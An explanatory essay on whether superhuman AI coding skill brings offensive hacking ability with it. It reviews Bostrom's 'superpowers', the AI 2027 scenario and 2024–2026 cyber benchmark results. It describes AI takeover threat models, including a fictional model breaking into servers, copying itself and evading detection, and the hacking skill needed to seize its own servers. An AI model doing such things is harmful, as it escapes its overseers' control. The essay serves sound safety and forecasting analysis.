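# Dangerous capabilities that may come with superhuman coding skill in AI

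## What does "AI research first" mean, and what is the bundling objection?

"AI research first" is the prediction that AI will do nearly all the work of building AI systems while it is still weak at most other things that confer power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, designing weapons or running factories. People do most of this work on computers. They write training code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. AI developers have begun to hand parts of it to AI. According to several forecasts, AI will do nearly all of it before long, and in some of them this happens before AI becomes strong in most of those other areas.

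Planning depends on whether AI research skill arrives before dangerous capabilities. If it does, developers will for a while have systems that speed up research, including safety research, but can't yet do much damage on their own. Otherwise, the first system good enough to do the research will already be dangerous, and its safeguards will have to be ready before anyone switches it on.

The bundling objection is that AI research relies on software, so an AI that programs well enough to do the research may also program well enough to break into computers, operate them without help and interfere with the machinery they control. "Bundling" means that several abilities arrive together because they share skills, training or tools. More bundling shortens "the gap", the time between AI reaching a stated level of research skill and a stated level of some other dangerous ability. The gap is negative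 if the other ability comes first.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a widely read list of the abilities that confer power in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He names six tasks that an AI seeking to take control of the world would have to be good at, and says an AI that excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the same six.

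| Superpower | What the skill consists of | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and related research | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Steal money and computing power, escape confinement, hijack infrastructure |
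| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Buy influence and resources |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do together. An AI could fall far short of that and still shut down a hospital's network. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* uses a lower threshold, "crucial capabilities", which are abilities that could lead to catastrophe and could appear at any stage from narrow AI to full superintelligence. The dispute over bundling is mostly about these more modest abilities.

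Intelligence amplification has a special role in Bostrom's account because it can produce the other five. He distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building itself the skill it lacks. An AI that is good enough at improving AI can indirectly gain every other intellectual ability, including empathy and political sense. Bostrom suggests that an AI in the early stages of improving itself might be strong in mathematics, programming and computer science but poor at much that comes naturally to people. In his takeover story, the AI improves itself first and only then escapes confinement by hacking or persuasion. If it can do neither, he adds, it may first have to use its skill at intelligence amplification to learn how. This is the purest form of "AI research first", in which hacking skill is a product of research skill.

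Bostrom does not commit to it, though. He thinks creating any one of the superpowers looks about as hard as creating general machine intelligence, and says it is unclear whether an AI could have some of them for long without acquiring the rest. He also raises something close to bundling when he says that an AI specialised in engineering might need a wide range of other faculties just to understand requests, cope with unexpected faults and procure materials.

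In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant agrees that intelligence amplification looks the most important of the six but denies that it is the only one that would be enough. A very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and an AI that hacks well could steal the money to hire them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubts the more basic assumption that greater intelligence brings greater power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. If he is right, an AI could get much smarter through research and gain less power than Bostrom expects.

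### Why expect research first?

The most direct reason is that developers want it. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is racing Chinese and American rivals. The more of its own research OpenBrain can automate, the faster it can go, so it concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. The resulting model, Agent-1, is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". A footnote attributes this partly to deliberate priority and partly to the company's own extensive code. In early 2026 of the scenario, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a research acceleration of 1.5, meaning the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

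Another reason is that a computer can check many of the results. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest where a program can grade the answer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement to the scenario, bases one of its forecasts on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks such as writing training scripts and speeding up existing code. Each task has an objective scoring function, so researchers can compare human experts and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on the same scale.

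AI research also needs little contact with the outside world. An AI can write a training script, run it in the developer's data centre and read the score without dealing with customers or doing physical lab work. By contrast, it needs people to practise persuasion on, and machines and suppliers to manufacture things.

These are decent reasons to expect research before persuasion or manufacturing, but much weaker reasons to expect research before hacking, because a computer can check hacking too and hackers can practise on one isolated machine. In a "capture the flag" contest, the standard hacking exercise, a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the text is either right or wrong. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, starts from a collection of 40 such tasks from four professional-level contests. The fastest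 human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to complete them. The developers' intention is therefore the only reason on the list that favours research over hacking, and it helps only if training for research doesn't also produce hacking skill.

The bundling objection applies to forecasts that expect a specialist AI, but some forecasts of automated research don't depend on the order in which abilities arrive. The abstract of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a public conversation with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes hundreds of millions of AGIs automating AI research. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is by definition good at most intellectual work, so these systems would have the other abilities from the start.

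### The bundling argument

In premises, the argument is short:

1. To become superhuman at AI research, an AI needs very strong software skill.
2. An AI with software skill that strong also has other abilities that confer power, above all the ability to break into computers.
3. So an AI that is superhuman at AI research never has that skill alone.

AI 2027 itself includes a version of premise 2. The training environments that teach Agent-1 to program and browse the web on its own also make it a good hacker. Its successor Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, could probably break into other companies' AI servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection. In the scenario, research ability comes first, and hacking ability follows closely as a by-product.

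Premise 2 relies on some terms from computer security. Suppose an online shop shows each receipt at a web address that ends in the order number, and its software doesn't check who is requesting it. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. If a customer changes the last digit and sees a stranger's name and home address, they have an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability to make the system do what its owner forbids. A short script that goes through all the order numbers is a better exploit for the same vulnerability. Until the shop's programmers learn about the missing check, it is a *zero-day*, because they have had zero days to fix it. Offensive cyber ability is the ability to find vulnerabilities and use them to gain access or control.

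A real intrusion usually takes many steps of this sort, with the attacker using one machine to get into the next. Evaluators test for this with a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which an attacker has to get from first access to a final goal, such as stealing a protected file. Someone who is good at finding single flaws can still fail to reach that goal.

The argument works only if "very strong" in premise 1 and "that strong" in premise 2 mean the same level. If research needs a level of software skill that brings only mediocre hacking, the conclusion is true but not worrying. Two kinds of measure help specify these levels. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need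 only minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the measure standard for software tasks, and Dean defines a "hacking horizon" in a similar way. However, he counts the hours of a top professional team of five, so an hour on his scale represents much more work than an hour on METR's. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds give "dangerous" a written definition, but the developer writes it.

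### Coding is only one part of AI research

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it's easy to read too much into it. Software skill is necessary for AI research but far from sufficient. Researchers also have to choose which questions are worth asking, design experiments that could answer them, and judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

Forecasters call an AI that has mastered only the programming a *superhuman coder*. It does the programming work of the best human engineers faster and more cheaply than they do. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That comes to 900 times the coding output of the human staff, even if every engineer were as good as the best. The definition covers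 implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first such system would have at least middling "research taste" by the standards of frontier researchers, but they don't require it.

AI 2027 makes the same distinction. In its scenario, at the start of 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at research engineering but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study next.

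Even the programming is less uniform than a benchmark suggests. According to *Timelines Forecast*, an AI with top marks on RE-Bench would still have to handle codebases of half a million lines, manage several interacting projects, and work from a vague description without ready-made tests of success before it was a superhuman coder. For the last of these, the two authors' median estimates were six months and three months of progress at the 2024 rate, while professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated about eighteen months. These figures date from April 2025 and, as the authors say, rest heavily on intuition; they published a revamped model at the end of that year. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* finds the same difficulty within a single, clearly stated job. A team of agents told to make one piece of code run faster still has to work out which approach to try first, who does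 what, and how to put the parts back together.

All this supports the bundling objection. If research requires judgement on top of programming, and hacking requires rather less on top of it, then an AI could have all the software skill that premise 2 requires and still be unable to do research alone. A defender of research first can reply that the AI doesn't have to work alone. Human scientists can supply the judgement while AI writes the code, and research may then speed up a lot before any AI is a superhuman researcher. So it matters whether "research skill" means what the AI can do unaided or how much faster the whole laboratory works.

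### Three claims under one name

People who invoke bundling can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

The weak version, which Dean relies on, is that the abilities tend to arrive together. Once AI solves every task in his collection, he has no hacking benchmark left to extrapolate, so he uses research acceleration instead and assumes it is "highly correlated with hacking capabilities". On that assumption, his forecast for the leading company is as follows.

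| Date in the forecast | Research acceleration | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours |

Dean assumed the correlation, so these numbers can't be evidence for it, but they do show how little the weak version settles. Ten participants in a security forecasting session collectively estimated how good at hacking an AI would have to be to seize control of the well-defended servers it runs on. Dean reads their answer as a horizon of roughly 3,000 hours. Although the two abilities rise together throughout his forecast, the leading company reaches that horizon around October 2027, about two months after research is already moving 25 times as fast.

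According to the strong version, nobody could build an AI that had one ability without the other. A single model that programs superbly but can't hack well would refute it. A model that merely refuses to hack would not, because it has a *withheld ability*, which it still possesses but which refusals, filters or access rules keep from some users. Plenty of excellent programmers have never written an exploit, but this is weak evidence against the strong version, since people specialise because they have limited time to learn, and a model that has read most of the internet doesn't have that limit. The disagreement depends partly on whether intelligence is one thing or a collection of separate abilities. If it is a collection, somebody has to show for each pair of abilities that they come together. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies the treatment of the nature of intelligence as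 the biggest problem with Bostrom's book.

A third claim is that hacking skill arrives before research skill. This doesn't follow from either of the other two, because unrelated abilities can arrive in any order, and abilities that improve together can still become dangerous years apart if one is dangerous at a much lower level. The main reason to believe the claim is that hacking gives faster feedback. It is usually clear within minutes whether an exploit works, while a choice of research direction may take months to prove good or bad, so there is far less data for training research skill.

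Only the claim about order would make the gap negative, and it's also the easiest to make true by choosing definitions. Someone who counts a single solved contest task as dangerous hacking, but won't call research skill superhuman until progress runs 25 times faster, has decided that hacking comes first before looking at any model.

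## Has hacking ability risen together with coding ability?

Hacking and coding ability have both risen quickly since 2024, and the best estimates show them rising at nearly the same pace until early 2026. In April 2026 hacking ability jumped ahead, at least for a while. Most of the jump was in building exploits. The evidence for a jump in finding vulnerabilities, which models were already good at, is much weaker.

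Models' hacking scores have risen from a low base since early 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, grades its hacking tasks by the skill a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by 2025. On Cybench, the collection of 40 contest tasks that Dean's forecast starts from, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Irregular also has harder tasks, which it keeps private so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Models solved almost none of these until mid-2025 and about 60% by that autumn. In anything resembling a real intrusion, they still needed people to set the goals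 and correct their mistakes.

### Building exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

One of their tests uses Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in it, which Mozilla has since fixed. Asked to turn them into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test and got part of the way another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had already done the finding, so the difference between the two models is in exploit building alone. (The 181 are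 successful attempts, which isn't the same as 181 different vulnerabilities.)

Carlini and colleagues also ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in about a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash (level 1) to full control over what the program does next (level 5). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3, and none at level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5, all ten in fully patched software.

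A crash shows only that an attacker can break a program, which is far short of an exploit. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, criticize most earlier benchmarks for treating the two as the same. They split the path to an exploit into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. Their test set has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets a description of each vulnerability and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the vulnerability itself. A program checks each capability, using random values so that a model can't pass by printing the expected answer.

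Eight publicly available models reached the flawed code on nearly every bug, and many of their attempts caused crashes. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran code of its choosing, on one bug and with the help of OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing on 18 of the 41 bugs without such help.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) raises that count to 21 by including runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. The paper also gives results for ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 known vulnerabilities, with up to two hours per attempt and some standard defences turned off.

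| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine | Working exploit from a vulnerability already found | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz, about 7,000 entry points | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, 41 vulnerabilities | Running code of the model's choosing | 0 | 18 |
| ExploitGym, 898 vulnerabilities | Running forbidden code through the intended vulnerability | 15 | 157 |

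The first two rows are a developer's reports about its own product. University researchers led the work on the other two benchmarks, which makes those results more convincing, but they are only partly independent because Anthropic ran its own models on both. Lee and Brumley then verified the ExploitBench transcripts. A tenfold difference on ExploitGym is still hard to explain by small differences in how people ran the test.

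Opus 4.6 scored low, and as late as March 2026 Anthropic described it as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A model could therefore be good at the parts of security work closest to ordinary programming, such as reading and repairing code, and still build almost no exploits. This counts against the view that coding skill immediately brings every kind of hacking skill, but much less against the weak version of bundling, since Mythos Preview was good at both.

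### Finding vulnerabilities

Mythos Preview's discoveries of security flaws got at least as much attention as its exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave it the source code of widely used programs, on machines cut off from the internet, and asked it to look for flaws. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. That search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. By April, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated as high or critical in severity. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

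Mythos Preview did not exploit every flaw it found. It failed to build a working exploit for a serious flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from their host. Carlini and colleagues thought another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard for anyone to exploit.

All this shows that Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities that people missed, but not how much better it is than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, examines that question. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this apparent leap in ability may be due to spending, since Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its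 models. An older model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws.

There is some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a startup, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased with Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a large codebase for it. I think the results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, are better evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably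 lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Being able to build an exploit helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

A test that requires both coding and hacking skill can't show how much each improved. Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Thieves had robbed all 12 after the models' training data ended, so the thefts could not have been in that data. Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in every contract, taking a simulated $35 million compared with about $20 million for the next-best model, though totals like these can depend mostly on two or three of the richest contracts.

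### Carrying out a whole attack

AISI tests whole attacks on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

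The average number of steps completed rose by little more than a third, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. Part of this difference arises because a takeover requires every step to succeed. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time will complete the whole chain in about 3% of attempts. At 97% per step, that rises to about 38%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, so this calculation doesn't accurately represent the range, but it shows how a steady gain in skill can look like a sudden leap on any test that counts only finished attacks. The same applies to exploits, which also need every stage to work.

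Other developers' models weren't far behind, so strong hacking skill wasn't limited to one model or one company's training. No model could complete AISI's expert-level contest tasks before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that about a year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on them and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" twice in ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

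"The Last Ones" was an easy target in important ways. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Is hacking growing faster than coding?

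Researchers can use the time horizon as a common unit to compare the two abilities over time. AISI calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes on self-contained hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether these results marked a new trend or a one-off break.

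A separate group, Lyptus Research, applied METR's method to hacking with help from ten professional security experts. Its results, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, are close to AISI's. AISI calculated the software figures below from METR's data.

| Ability and source | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
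| Hacking, Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, AISI, before Mythos Preview | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Software, METR's data, without Mythos Preview | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Software, METR's data, with Mythos Preview | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.0 months |

Before Mythos Preview, hacking and software skill were growing at about the same rate, with software perhaps growing slightly faster. The difference is too small to mean much, since leaving out any single model changes AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

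AISI's method can't measure how far hacking ability has jumped since. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a low limit that keeps results comparable with older ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

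Epoch AI gets around this with a cyber index that puts about fifteen benchmarks on a single scale, including contest tasks, cyber ranges, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Most measure exploit building, and only one is about defence. Epoch AI adjusts the scores where some of a benchmark's tasks look impossible. On ExploitGym, for instance, it assumes only about 65% of the vulnerabilities allow the required exploit. It then fits a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and uses it to work out when a model with a given score should have appeared.

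On that measure, Mythos Preview arrived about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals are wide and overlap, but even their low ends are ahead of the trend. However, the index isn't independent of the results already described. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own smart-contract test.

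METR's software data show no such jump. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which suggests the model is only slightly ahead of the trend. However, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's 7-month lead for hacking is for the stronger version that partners received in April. Epoch AI found the early version's hacking ability very close to that of GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead. A fair comparison would therefore put hacking perhaps 3 months ahead of its trend and software near its own. A lead in months and a change in doubling time are also different statistics, and one extra model can't change a doubling time very much.

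I think the two abilities rise together, but not always at the same rate. A developer who judged a new model's hacking ability by its coding scores in April 2026 would have been badly wrong. The similar growth rates before then are weaker evidence for bundling than they look, because almost everything AI does improved over those two years. Two abilities with nothing in common except bigger models and more money would also have risen together.

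### Results since September 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in August and released it on 3 September. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity from the same internal tests. Outside testers then measured the model's hacking ability.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real, current software and devices with no planted flaws, which avoids a major weakness of contest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

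Astra's general ability rose less dramatically. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, which pools tests from many fields, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year, so the four-point gap equals three to four months of progress at that rate. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the model with the autumn's best-known hacking results wasn't the best programmer. Coding scores don't show whether Fable 5.1 can hack as well as Astra.

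The older exploit tests were no longer useful for comparing the best models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench less than four months after Lee and Brumley published Mythos Preview's results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that this score combines five attempts per vulnerability, and that OpenAI warns the model may have seen these old flaws in training. That worry is justified, because noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score falls to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorization could also have inflated earlier models' scores on known flaws, which is one reason to give more weight to tests on new ones.

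AISI responded to saturated tests with a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

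This is the strongest public result so far, because the models had to do original security research to get through. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what ordinary users can get from them. A configuration mistake also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

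The most important omission is still a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular tests evasion separately with small, self-contained tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. So the skill that matters most against a defended network hardly improved between the two models, though they were far apart on almost everything else.

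## Does learning to program cause the hacking ability?

Learning to program probably accounts for part of AI's hacking ability. Much of hacking is debugging with a different aim, so practice at one should help with the other. However, better general reasoning improves both, and developers also deliberately train some models for security work. The public evidence suggests that most of a strong model's hacking skill arrives without separate security training, but nobody outside the AI companies can yet say how much of it comes from learning to code in particular.

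The cause of the hacking ability matters for the bundling argument. If programming practice produces it, any AI that learns to do the software part of AI research will also learn to hack, whereas developers could stop training AIs to hack if they are adding the skill deliberately.

### Where debugging and hacking overlap

Suppose a calendar app sometimes puts a meeting on the wrong day. A programmer reads the code that handles dates and guesses which assumption is wrong, perhaps that everyone lives in the same time zone. They run the app with a date that should trigger the bug, and keep revising the guess until they can reproduce the bug at will.

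Security research goes through the same loop as ordinary programming. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, it typically read the code to guess where one might be, then ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code or using a debugger where necessary. It finished with either a bug report and steps to reproduce the bug, or a statement that there was no bug.

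The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, now patched, shows how ordinary the reasoning can be. When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, which was harmless on its own.

Further on, the code deleted a gap if the reported range covered it, which required the range to start at or before the gap. It added a new gap if the range started beyond everything the receiver had acknowledged. No starting number can meet both conditions, so the code had no safe way to handle both at once.

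But these numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose someone decides which of two hours comes first by taking the shorter way round the clock face. By this rule, 2 comes before 4, but 9 comes both after 4 (five hours later) and before 2 (five hours earlier). OpenBSD compared its numbers in much the same way, which works as long as they are close together, as they always are in legitimate traffic. A false starting number that was far enough away met both conditions. The code deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach the new gap to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

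A programmer investigating a crash would look for the same things, a missing check and a case that "can't happen" but does. But debugging usually starts from a symptom, and ordinary traffic never produced one here. A security researcher has to think of inputs that no ordinary user would send. Mythos Preview needed only a short prompt to start looking for them.

| Step | Ordinary debugging | Hacking | Shared? |
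|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Work out what it should do | The same, sometimes without the source code | Mostly |
| Guess which assumption fails | Usually start from a symptom | Often start with no symptom | Mostly |
| Run the program and observe | Reproduce the fault | Reproduce the fault | Yes |
| Revise the guess | Until the cause is clear | Until the flaw is usable | Yes |
| Turn the fault into control | Unnecessary, since the aim is to fix it | Essential | Partly |
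| Choose a target | Someone reports a bug | The attacker decides what is worth attacking | No |
| Stay hidden | Unnecessary | Often essential | No |
| Work against a live defender | The bug doesn't react | The defender may | No |

Exploit building is the hardest row to classify. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark of that name, says it takes more than reading source code. The attacker also has to work out how a running program arranges its memory, craft inputs that meet tight constraints, and get past several defences in a row. Most people who write business software never do anything like this.

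Some AI researchers do work that is closer to exploit building, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, describes a test in which a model has to write fast, correct code for OpenAI's own hardware. The model has to understand an unfamiliar machine's limits and debug what goes wrong on it. Another test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, or about 32 of the 41. So AI research needs a good deal of debugging, some of it at the low level where exploit builders work.

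Astra's hacking scores roughly match the table. It averaged 100% on Irregular's small, self-contained tasks for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on those for evasion, which has no counterpart in debugging. There were only 22 tasks in total, so the exact percentages mean little. Mathur reports that AISI watched both Astra models form and test their own hypotheses on the much larger Zero Energy range.

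### Three possible causes

The overlap makes it plausible that programming practice produces hacking skill, but other explanations fit the same facts.

*Direct transfer* means that learning to program makes a model better at hacking, because hacking uses the same steps. A model that has tracked down the causes of thousands of failing tests has already practised most of the steps needed to find the OpenBSD flaw.

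A *common cause* raises both programming and hacking skill without either helping the other. General ability is one candidate, since a larger model may reason better about everything. Another is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success. It suits programming, mathematics and hacking because a program can check the results.

*Deliberate cyber training* means the developer trains the model on security tasks. Some developers have good commercial reasons to do this, because defenders will pay for a model that finds flaws in their systems before attackers do.

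| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Extra programming practice raises hacking scores, especially on the shared steps | Extra programming practice leaves hacking scores unchanged |
| Common cause | Training on other checkable subjects, such as mathematics, raises hacking scores about as much | Only training on code raises them |
| Deliberate cyber training | Hacking improves mainly in models that developers trained for it | Models without such training hack just as well |

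All three explanations could apply to the same model, so the dispute is over how much each contributes. Direct transfer would support the bundling argument most strongly. A common cause would allow more exceptions, because a developer who trained an AI in an unusually narrow way might get programming skill without hacking ability.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about training

Writing for Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues say the company "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, and that these came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that's right, a developer can produce the best exploit-building model of its time without intending to.

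The statement supports direct transfer less than it seems to. It lists improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, but only the first is specific to programming. The other two would help with nearly any long task. OpenAI's browser test of Astra shows how much autonomy can matter. Astra took 29 hours to build its first working attack. Experts then found that the target lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A model that knew as much about browsers but gave up after an hour would not have built a working attack.

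The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out training on security material that nobody deliberately selected. General training covers a large share of the public internet, including published accounts of how people exploited real flaws. OpenAI reports that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was supposed to use, recalled a different known one by its catalogue number, and used that one to take control of the program. The model relied on remembered security knowledge, which neither debugging practice nor general intelligence would have supplied.

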